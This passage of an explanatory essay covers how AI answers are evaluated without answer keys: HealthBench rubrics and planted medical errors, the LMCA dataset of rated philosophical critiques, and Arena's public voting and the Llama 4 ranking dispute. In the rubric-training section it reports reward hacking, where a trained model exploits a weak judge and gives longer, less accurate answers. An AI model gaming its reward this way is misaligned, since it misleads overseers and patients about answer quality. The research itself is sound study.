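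OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional instead, because gains on it have predicted gains on OpenAI's private tests much better. The test is deliberately difficult. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the test's examples come from doctors who were trying to find the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. Doctors who wrote their own answers, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7.

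### Errors that no criterion mentions

The physicians who write a rubric have to guess what answers will contain. Under the invented rubric, an answer that told the parent how to keep the child safe until the ambulance arrived would get no points for that advice, however good it was. Mistakes the physicians didn't foresee also lose no points. The markers of the olympiad proofs could give points for sound approaches outside their scheme, but a HealthBench judge can apply only the rubric's criteria.

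Farrow and colleagues tested how often this happens. They took answers written by o3, had another model insert one medical error into each, and scored both versions with the same rubric. There were 13 types of error, including wrong doses, missed drug interactions and invented studies. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, checked 117 of the pairs. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

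The most common result was a tie. In one example, the answer with a hundredfold dosing error scored the same as the safe one. Farrow and colleagues summarise the results with a measure called paired AUROC:

AUROC = (share of pairs in which the original scores higher) + ½ × (share of ties)

A rubric would score 0.5 if it never detected the errors and 1 if it always did. HealthBench scored 0.599, and HealthBench Professional scored close to 0.5, probably in part because it averages only 2.16 criteria per question. This low score doesn't contradict OpenAI's reason for preferring HealthBench Professional, because a test may rank models well on average over many conversations and still miss a dangerous error in a single answer.

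Rubrics caught a planted error mainly when a criterion named the fact that had been changed. Reviewers agreed strongly that wrong doses and numerical thresholds mattered, yet rubrics were especially poor at catching them, because few rubric writers would think to list every number an answer might get wrong. The experiment doesn't show how often real answers contain errors that a rubric misses, because the original answers may already have contained mistakes and the planted errors may differ from the ones models usually make.

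Adding a criterion for each type of error helped. With a criterion about invented evidence, the judge caught 90.6% of the planted cases, but it also rejected real studies as a result, especially ones published after its training data ended. Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim in an answer against web searches. Among 380 pairs that had tied, this method flagged the planted error about 78% of the time. It also flagged something in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those flags were correct.

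### Rubrics written by models

Physicians' time is expensive, and a developer may want rubrics for tens of thousands of questions. Language models can write them, but a poor rubric can be worse than none. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, asked GPT-4o to pick the better of two answers, with and without rubrics that it had written itself. They used JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and a larger set of pairs on which people had voted:

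| Rubric | Accuracy on JudgeBench | Agreement with people's votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written from the question and sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Refined by Shen and colleagues' method | 73.3% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o did worse than chance on JudgeBench when it used a rubric written from the question alone. Such rubrics can miss important qualities, reward the wrong thing, or count the same quality several times. For example, a rubric might give separate points for telling the parent to go to hospital, calling the situation urgent, and advising against waiting, although almost any answer that does one will do the others.

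The refinement method starts with eight sample answers. If more than two of them meet a criterion, a model splits it into more specific ones, since a criterion that most answers meet does little to distinguish them. The method then removes criteria that overlap and any that favour a weak model's answer over GPT-4o's. It also gives less weight to criteria that tend to be met together. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from about 7 criteria to about 20.

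The rule about the weak model is a shortcut for finding criteria that reward the wrong thing. Stronger models usually give better answers, but not on every point. If GPT-4o tended to sound too certain and the weaker model did not, the rule could remove a useful criterion about overconfidence.

### Training against a rubric

Developers also use rubrics to train models by reinforcement learning, where a judge's score for each answer serves as the reward, as the result of a game would for a game-playing system. Programs can score answers in mathematics and coding, and rubrics extend the method to questions with no single right answer. Shen and colleagues' refined rubrics raised the training score of one small model by up to 160%, compared with 10–20% for earlier rubrics. The model also improved on HealthBench Hard, and this is better evidence because physicians wrote that test's criteria independently.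 But both scores come from rubrics, so neither would reveal a fault that rubrics tend to share.

A model can learn to raise its score without giving better answers, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Mahmoud and colleagues studied two ways this can happen. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions. Either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) scored its answers against model-written rubrics, and three leading models then checked the scores.

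With the weak judge, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria that had just begun to earn the model credit. On medical questions, the share of this new credit that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The weak judge's score kept rising, but the model's HealthBench score peaked partway through and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still improving at the end.

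The second problem remained even with the stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three checkers to compare the trained model's medical answers with those of the original model. When the checkers used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. When they judged the answers without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the ratings without the rubric changed as follows:

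| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The likely cause is that rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76.1% and 22.5%. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead someone. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong.

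This evidence is limited because the researchers did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would remove the harm, and they trained each version only once. No doctors compared the answers, so the verdict against the trained model comes from other language models. However, a bias towards long answers can't explain that verdict, because the language models rejected the longer answers.

Several teams have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave judges known biases to see when a model began to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to tailor its answers to a fixed list. Leaving out criteria can't help with an error that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor*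 (2026) describes a way to repair faulty rubrics before training starts, which might help with such errors.

A more direct check is to have doctors compare whole answers. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), one group of physicians answered representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel reviewed 3,500 responses, comparing the physicians' answers with those from models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and older models, and found that it missed warning signs or failed to ask for necessary context less often. Panel members could object to a dangerous dose even if no written criterion covered it. But OpenAI ran the comparison itself and uses physicians' feedback to shape ChatGPT's health answers, so doctors outside its network might rate the same answers differently.

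## Philosophical arguments without an answer key: the LMCA dataset

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question *conceptual* if nobody has a realistic way of finding out the correct answer and there is no widely accepted method for resolving it, but people can still make progress by considering arguments. Philosophers who disagree about free will, for example, can't wait for a test result or an outcome to settle the question, as doctors who disagree about a patient sometimes can. Most questions in ethics are conceptual, but the question of whether a chemical causes cancer is not. Some subjects involve both kinds of question. Anyone choosing a voting system has to ask what makes an outcome fair, which is conceptual, and whether a list of fairness conditions contradicts itself, which a mathematician can settle with a proof.

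Cooper and Oesterheld's team at Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, built a dataset called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Each item contains a text defending some view (the "position"), a critique of that position, and at least one expert's ratings of the critique. The main test measures how well a model judges arguments, rather than how well it writes them, by having the model rate the same critique and comparing its ratings with the experts'.

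### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

The central idea is that people who disagree about a conclusion may still agree on how good an argument is. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Bob could reply that people often think it wrong to kill one person to save several, even if the outcome is better. Or he could reply that the theory has problems if the universe contains infinite well-being.

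A utilitarian and an opponent can agree that both replies are sensible if Alice has not already dealt with them. They can also agree that the first is more central to the theory but relies on people's intuitions, while the second is easier to make watertight. If Alice had said she was only defending utilitarianism for a finite world, the second would be almost irrelevant. Cooper and colleagues therefore think arguments are easier to rate when the rater can see what the other side has already said.

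They also point out that few of the large debates in philosophy have ended, although both sides often accept the same arguments as important and textbooks teach those arguments. This is good evidence that philosophers agree on which arguments matter, but weaker evidence that they would agree on how strong each one is.

Two people could also give every argument about utilitarianism the same rating and still disagree about what conclusion the arguments support when taken together. A high LMCA score is therefore some evidence that a model can help a person think through a philosophical question, but much weaker evidence that the model would reach the right answer.

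The dataset has grown since the paper, which describes 951 critiques with 1,458 ratings. The August 2026 release has 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). The examples and detailed validation results below come from the earlier paper.

The positions come from books, blogs, magazines, students' coursework and other sources. Models wrote 478 of the paper's 951 critiques. To find difficult critiques, the team had its best model judges rate a large number written by models, then picked many that the judges disagreed on.

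### The seven ratings

Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What the rater decides |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can work out exactly what it means |
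| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one issue |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Centrality multiplied by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and that Z follows from either, so Z has a 75% chance. If X were false, the chance of Z would fall to 50%, which is a third lower, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. A critique that completely refuted X would have a strength of 1, making the product 1/3. A critique that only halved the chance of X would have a strength of 0.5, making the product 1/6. This matches the drop in the chance of Z from 75% to 62.5%, which is a sixth lower.

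Raters often can't tell whether a critique makes a strong point about something minor or a weak point about something important. For one critique of approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, four raters gave strengths from 0.55 to 0.94. The products of their strength and importance ratings were closer together, from 0.21 to 0.34, and their overall ratings ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35. Cooper and colleagues therefore score critiques by the product, never by either number alone.

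The overall rating starts from this product, which the rater then adjusts for insight, clarity, errors and padding. A critique that contains a perfect refutation but is otherwise confused and full of errors might get 0.5.

Some of the rules exclude points that might sway an audience. A critique gets no credit for strength by pointing out that most philosophers reject a view, unless it also gives a reason to reject it. It also gets none for warning that a policy "could have other downsides" without naming one, because anyone proposing the policy already knows that. The raters call such a point "priced in". If a position is ambiguous, they mainly use the plausible reading that makes the critique weakest.

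### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

The argument for fluoridating Cheney's water failed because it went from facts about tooth decay to a claim about what the city should do. Many philosophers think that no set of purely factual premises can establish what anyone ought to do. One LMCA position offers a supposed counterexample, with characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
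2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to the position, both premises are descriptive, since one reports a belief and the other concerns whether her beliefs are true. The moral conclusion follows from them.

One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because reporting a belief doesn't endorse it. "Tom thinks the Earth is flat" makes no claim about the shape of the Earth. A better critique objects to the second premise. The conclusion follows only if Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs are among the true ones, so the second premise implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, and that is a moral claim. Three experts (Oesterheld, Cooper and Nguyen, in that order) rated both critiques, and Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rated the first:

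| | Critique of premise 1: experts | Critique of premise 1: Opus 4 | Critique of premise 2: experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

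In its written reasoning, Opus 4 identified the first premise as describing a belief, but it still treated the "ought" inside that belief as a hidden moral claim. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Adding worked examples to the prompt prevented some of these failures.

The experts' low ratings of the first critique don't depend on whether facts can ever establish what someone ought to do, because people on both sides of that question can see that the critique picks the wrong premise. The high ratings of the other critique are slightly more open to dispute, because a defender of the position could insist that whether a belief is true is always a descriptive matter.

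### From ratings to a score

The paper's main measure is the *weighted pairwise ranking error*, which checks whether a model puts critiques of the same position in the right order. Take two critiques, i and j, and suppose the expert's overall ratings are r_i and r_j, with r_i the higher. If the model's ratings are m_i and m_j, its loss on the pair is:

- 0 if m_i > m_j
- (r_i − r_j) / 2 if m_i = m_j
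- r_i − r_j if m_i < m_j

A model that reverses the order loses the whole gap between the expert's ratings, and a model that calls a tie loses half of it. The evaluator averages the losses over all pairs for a position, then over all positions. Here is an invented example with three critiques:

| | Expert | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First critique | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Second critique | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
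| Third critique | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Each model gets one of the three pairs in the wrong order. Model A reverses the second and third critiques and loses 0.45 − 0.43 = 0.02, so its average loss is about 0.007. Model B reverses the first and second and loses 0.45, so its average loss is 0.15. This difference is reasonable, because a gap of 0.02 may be noise in the expert's ratings, while a gap of 0.45 probably isn't.

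A simpler measure, the average squared difference between ratings, gave odd results because an uncertain model scores better on it by staying near the middle of the scale. Only a few of the best models in 2025 scored better than a program that gave every critique the dataset's average rating, a little over 0.3.

GPT-5 had a ranking error of 0.080 in 2025, compared with 0.146 for GPT-4o and 0.173 for random ratings. Random ratings should lose about half of the total gap, and GPT-5's error was a little under half of theirs, so it lost a little under a quarter of the gap.

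The 2026 release instead scores a model by the Pearson correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100, according to the research group Epoch AI. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, so a model that was consistently stricter than the experts could still score well. Higher is also now better, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the paper's error rates.

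### What the raters could and couldn't resolve

To find out how far experts agree, six of them rated critiques from a shared set of 52, covering 19 positions. Four rated all 52, a fifth rated the first 43, and a sixth rated the first 23. They first worked without seeing each other's ratings. Then they discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were told to change a rating only because of a point about the critique itself, not because others disagreed.

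For this comparison, Cooper and colleagues used a weighted average of the differences on the separate ratings, with the overall rating counting for half. Opus 4's ratings of the first Aunt Dahlia critique differ from Cooper's by 0.73 on this measure, a very large error. The raters' average differences from the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 after it. GPT-5's average difference was 0.169.

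This comparison favours the humans, because each rater's own final ratings are part of the average and GPT-5's are not. Comparing everyone with Cooper's first ratings avoids this problem. On the 209 critiques that Oesterheld also rated, his ratings differed from hers by 0.139, while GPT-5's differed from hers by 0.208. Two other raters' ratings were also closer to hers than GPT-5's were.

The raters reduced most of the large disagreements to a difference of at most 0.3 between any two people. Most often, they had read the position or critique differently or disagreed about how much detail a refutation needs. Large differences on correctness usually came from misjudging the proportion of true statements and were easy to fix. Some disagreements were about whether a line of argument was basically right.

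Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible. Another concerned a critique of the view that only active interference by others can reduce people's freedom, so poverty doesn't. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that because both are equally unable to walk, it would be strange to call only the second person unfree. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, while Cooper gave it 0.35. They disagreed about how convincing the example was, which a closer reading could not settle.

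The third was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. The critique is that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, partly because someone who proposes forced moves may already have considered this objection and accepted the loss of choice. To rate the critique, a rater has to decide how much weight the right deserves, which is close to the question that divided the council in Two Rivers.

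These cases limit the central idea without refuting it. If a position depends on God's existence and a critique simply denies that God exists, a rater still has to take a side on the conclusion. Cooper and colleagues found that such cases caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation did. They conclude that rating arguments can reduce subjectivity a lot but can't remove it.

### One principal rater and a ceiling of 85

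Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the paper and provided about 65% of all the ratings. In the 2026 release, she rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. Most critiques have no second rating, so the reference is often one person's opinion.

Relying on one person has some advantages. Cooper applies the rubric with one set of habits, and she could recheck her own work. In the validation set, her first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123. Rechecking them before she saw the others' ratings reduced this to 0.077, so many of the differences were apparently slips she could find herself.

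The example about legs shows the disadvantage. The four raters' average is 0.63, but if only Cooper had rated that critique, the reference would have been 0.35, and a model that agreed with the other three would have lost points.

Cooper also rechecked the ratings where she differed most from the strongest model judges. This should catch mistakes, but not those the models shared, so it may have moved the reference slightly towards the models' ratings.

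Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that LMCA's agreement ceiling is about 85. A model that learned Cooper's personal habits could score above 85 without judging arguments any better.

### Testing a model against itself

An evaluator can also look for contradictions between a model's own answers, which requires no expert rating. Suppose one copy of a model gives a 30% chance that some AI systems are conscious, and another copy gives a 40% chance that some are conscious and deserve legal protection. The second claim includes the first, so it can't be more likely. At least one of the numbers must be wrong, even though nobody knows the correct ones.

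This rule, P(A) ≥ P(A and B), is one of 18 types of constraint in ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), which the same team built. For each constraint, a model must give probabilities or an order of preference. Models generated nearly 14,000 constraints, but only the 567 that the researchers checked and approved count towards the published score. The checking matters because a badly worded constraint could make consistent answers look contradictory. Other consistency tests use different rules. *LogiConBench* (2026) gives the example of a model that accepts that one sentence entails a second and that the second entails a third, but denies that the first entails the third.

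Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. If a model contradicts itself on a set of questions, people have a reason not to trust its reasoning on them. But absurd views can be consistent, and a model that answered 50% to both questions about AI consciousness would pass that check without reasoning about either.

The team's third test, DTBench, again uses questions with correct answers. It covers decision theory, the study of rational choice, especially cases where a choice is evidence about what others have predicted or what copies of the chooser will do. In the classic case, Newcomb's problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box only if they predicted that the player would take it alone.

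Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence of what is in the box. Taking one box then has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, compared with $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000 for taking both. Causal decision theory starts from the fact that the choice can't change what is already in the box, so taking both always yields $1,000 more. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, but there is a correct answer about what each one recommends.

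DTBench separates these two kinds of question. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 capability questions with objectively correct answers, which count towards the score, and 130 attitude questions, such as whether to take one box, which don't. The questions are multiple choice, and random guessing would get 40% right. Oesterheld wrote most of them, and Cooper checked all the answers independently.

### The index and two forecasts

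The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines the three tests, weighting LMCA at 60% and ACCoRD and DTBench at 20% each. A score of 0 means random guessing, and the highest realistic score is about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. As of 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. The scores of leading models had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024.

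Anthropic's Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, so that test can hardly be used to tell better models apart any more. The best models scored well below the ceilings on the other two parts, LMCA and ACCoRD. The weights given to the three parts are also a choice. Cooper and colleagues plan to add new tests and retire those that most models can pass.

In August 2026 they loosely estimated that LMCA scores would start to level off near the ceiling around August 2027. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, extends the trend since 2023 and expects models to match human experts on LMCA in the first half of 2028. The two forecasts are closer than they look, because scores could start to level off some time before models match experts.

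Todd uses the trend to argue that AI is also improving quickly on tasks where nobody can easily check the answer, although he thinks conceptual reasoning may be improving more slowly than average. The trend is good evidence that models' ratings are getting closer to the experts', but the index doesn't yet measure the separate skill of coming up with good new arguments. The team has a method for measuring this, in which one model writes a critique and another rates it after seeing the experts' ratings of existing critiques of the same position.

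### Training a judge on the ratings

If models can predict expert ratings, developers may want to use them to train other models. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to turn Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, into a judge that predicts expert ratings. The researchers asked it for a single digit from 0 to 9 and averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. They then trained the model to put more probability on digits close to the expert's rating.

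Before training, the model was far too generous to bad critiques. The researchers looked at critiques in one test set that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

| Author of the weak critique | Number | Average rating, untrained | Rated 0.9 or higher, untrained | Rated 0.9 or higher, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained judge gave top marks to about 17 of the weak model-written critiques and about four of the human ones. A model may mistake fluent, confident writing for a good argument, just as judges of medical answers sometimes credited points that an answer never made. The selection of critiques may also have contributed. The team deliberately included some that other model judges had rated too highly, so the model-written ones may have been unusually misleading. With only one test set, it is hard to tell how much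 each factor contributes.

Training helped on all five ways of splitting the data and closed about half of the gap between Qwen and the much stronger Opus 4.8. The judge may have merely learned to mark down writing that sounds like a model's. Cooper and colleagues had warned about this in the paper, because model-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak and long ones by the team are almost always strong. But the improvement held up when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the judge can't simply have memorised the original phrasing. When they translated the critiques into Mandarin, the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five splits. On one split, training four times as long halved the error in both languages compared with the untrained model.

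Some superficial cues could survive both rewording and translation. The experiment also used expert ratings, mostly Cooper's, for both training and testing. The results therefore show that the judge learned to predict her ratings of new critiques, which improves its judgement only to the extent that her ratings are right. The researchers expect reward hacking to be a major challenge if anyone trains a model against such a judge.

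### Agreement within a small group

The validation results come from six people, four of whom wrote the LMCA paper. People who work together and have similar training may share blind spots, which close agreement among them can't reveal. Long discussions could make this worse, since colleagues can persuade each other of something false. Telling raters not to give in to the majority reduces this risk but can't eliminate it.

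The best reply is that the raters didn't always agree. On one critique, they held opposite views about whether the conclusion was correct but largely agreed on how strong the argument was. We would expect this if the central idea is right, and it would be hard to explain if they had only been rating conclusions they liked. But this is one case, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

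The objection is also stronger for some items than others. Anyone can follow why the first Aunt Dahlia critique fails, so it hardly matters that the raters know each other. The example about legs depends on an intuition, and six other people might have split differently. It would help to report separate scores for critiques on which experts agree closely and those on which they don't, as it did with the chest X-rays, but most LMCA critiques have only one rater and would first need a second.

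A more direct test would have philosophers outside the group independently rate a sample of the critiques. If their ratings matched Cooper's about as well as her colleagues' did, the objection would be much weaker. The dataset isn't public, but researchers can request access.

The *AI Philosophy Competition* invited essays written mainly by AI, with a deadline of 31 October 2026. Its judges are a broader group of philosophers, including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. They will assess whole essays instead of single critiques, so their verdicts won't show whether the LMCA ratings are right. But if the organisers published each judge's marks, readers could see how much a more varied panel agrees.

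A wider panel may not have a stable standard either. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a three-year study of 16 philosophy scholars. In interviews, they consistently denied that AI could do real philosophy, but when they rated answers without knowing who had written them, they credited the AI with kinds of originality usually associated with human philosophers. The study is small, but it is a good reason to hide the author from the rater. LMCA's raters don't see the source of a critique, but they can often tell when a model wrote it.

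## Public votes on which answer is better: Arena and PRISM

The experts who rated philosophical arguments had a detailed rubric and spent hours discussing their differences. Visitors to Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, vote without a rubric or discussion. A visitor types any question and receives answers from two unnamed models. After the visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie, or rates both as bad, the site reveals the models' names.

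The method needs no reference answer, and a model can't simply memorise the test because visitors keep bringing new questions. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) analysed the first 240,000 votes and found that the votes agreed well with expert raters. But each voter decides what "better" means, and nobody asks them why they chose an answer.

### From votes to a rating

Counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a score. If R_A and R_B are the scores of models A and B, then

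P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A 100-point lead raises the leader's chance to about 64%, and a 200-point lead raises it to about 76%. Only the differences between scores matter, so a score of 1500 means nothing by itself. A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

The formula can compare two models that have never been matched against each other. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, it predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumptions behind such comparisons. The votes must be a fair sample, chains of comparisons must connect all the models, and preferences must be transitive, meaning that a model that beats B should also beat anything B beats.

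The formula also gives each model only one score, so it assumes that one scale of quality fits all voters. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. If every pair met equally often, the formula would give all three models the same score and predict an even split in each contest, even though every voter has a clear ranking.

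### Length, formatting and truth

In 2024 LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, wanted to know why a small model, GPT-4o-mini, ranked so high. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how it added style to the formula. Each model keeps its own strength, β, but the difference in style between the two answers can now also affect the vote:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

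Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length, and each γ is how much that feature sways voters. The program estimates the strengths and the γ values together. For length, z starts as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length. A gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. LMSYS then rescaled the features so that it could compare them.

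Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while lists, headings and bold type had 0.031 or less. A one-unit advantage in rescaled length would therefore give an otherwise equal answer about 56% of the votes. The correction moved some models a long way:

| Model | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |

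Like HealthBench's length adjustment, the correction can also penalise answers that are long for a good reason, such as explaining their reasoning. LMSYS acknowledged this and wanted to run randomised trials. In August 2025, the site stopped applying the correction by default to its ranking of models that search the web, because style had different effects there, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

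A ranking corrected for style still doesn't show which answers are true. In July 2026, Arena reported checking more than two million claims from its conversations. Search agents estimated the probability that each claim was correct, and the answer with the higher average won a separate contest on accuracy. About 87% of the claims in ordinary text conversations were true. Models that voters preferred were only slightly more accurate on average, and Arena called the two measures "largely orthogonal". This fits the persuasion experiments, in which people were poor at noticing false claims.

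Visitors can now choose a ranking that gives accuracy a weight of 25%. As the weight rises, OpenAI's models tend to gain or hold steady, while Anthropic's and Google's tend to fall or hold steady. Voters did not choose the 25% weight, which is a judgement about how much accuracy should count.

### Llama 4 and private testing

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a high Arena score for one of them, Maverick. The version on Arena differed from the one people could download. Willison (2025) quotes Arena as saying Meta should have made clear that the Arena version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the customized version's contests and added the downloadable version. The downloadable version ranked 32nd, while the customized one had entered in second place, as TechCrunch reported in *Meta's vanilla Maverick AI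 model ranks below rivals on a popular chat benchmark* (2025).

Singh and colleagues then found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena shortly before the release. Companies could test several versions at once, see the scores, and publish only the best. Scores depend partly on luck, so the highest of several will usually be too high. If a company submitted 27 identical copies of a model, each scored with a margin of error of about 20 points, the scores would typically vary by about 10 points around the true value, and the highest would average about 20 points above it.

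Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. The first gap must be luck, while the second may also reflect a real difference in how much voters liked the two versions.

They also argued that large companies got more data from the site. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of it and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had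 its own models on the leaderboard.

Arena co-founder Ion Stoica said the study contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis, according to TechCrunch's *Study accuses LM Arena of helping top AI labs game its benchmark* (2025). Arena also said that a company that chose to submit fewer models was not being treated unfairly, and that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense because people could not test them.

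The site has since tightened its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, allows every company to test several private variants. If a company releases one, its score is "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive. Those votes should remove the part of the advantage that comes from luck, but a variant picked for pleasing Arena's voters will go on pleasing them. Companies can still withdraw unreleased models and keep the results private, which Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to forbid.

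### Arena in late 2026

Arena is now a company with more than 10 million monthly users. By its own count, it has collected over 82 million votes and reached annualised revenue of $100 million. Blind voting has also spread to other sites. *DSArena* (2026) applies it to complete data-analysis reports and describes earlier versions for programming and questions about scientific literature.

The leading models are very close together. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site, gives these scores for general text conversations in the week to 22 November:

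| Rank | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 ± 6 | 18,286 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 |

The 26 points between first and tenth place mean that voters would prefer the leader to the tenth-place model about 54% of the time. On the separate ranking for building web pages, the gap was 81 points, which means they would prefer the leader about 61% of the time. Since late 2025, Arena has published a range of possible ranks for each model alongside its exact rank, which shows more clearly when the order is uncertain.

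Since May 2026, Arena has also collected votes from conversations that began with a single model, by turning a tenth of them into contests between two models. It found that voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation. It corrects for both biases in the same way as for style. Since September 2025, it has also removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns.

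Other rankings on the site use fewer votes or none. The ranking for agents, which carry out tasks with tools, also counts behaviour such as whether users download the files. Arena's *Product Changelog* describes AutoEvals, introduced in July, which rank models with a program trained on millions of past votes. These are much faster, but they can only reflect the preferences of the people who voted. Arena reported in September that ordinary model judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do.

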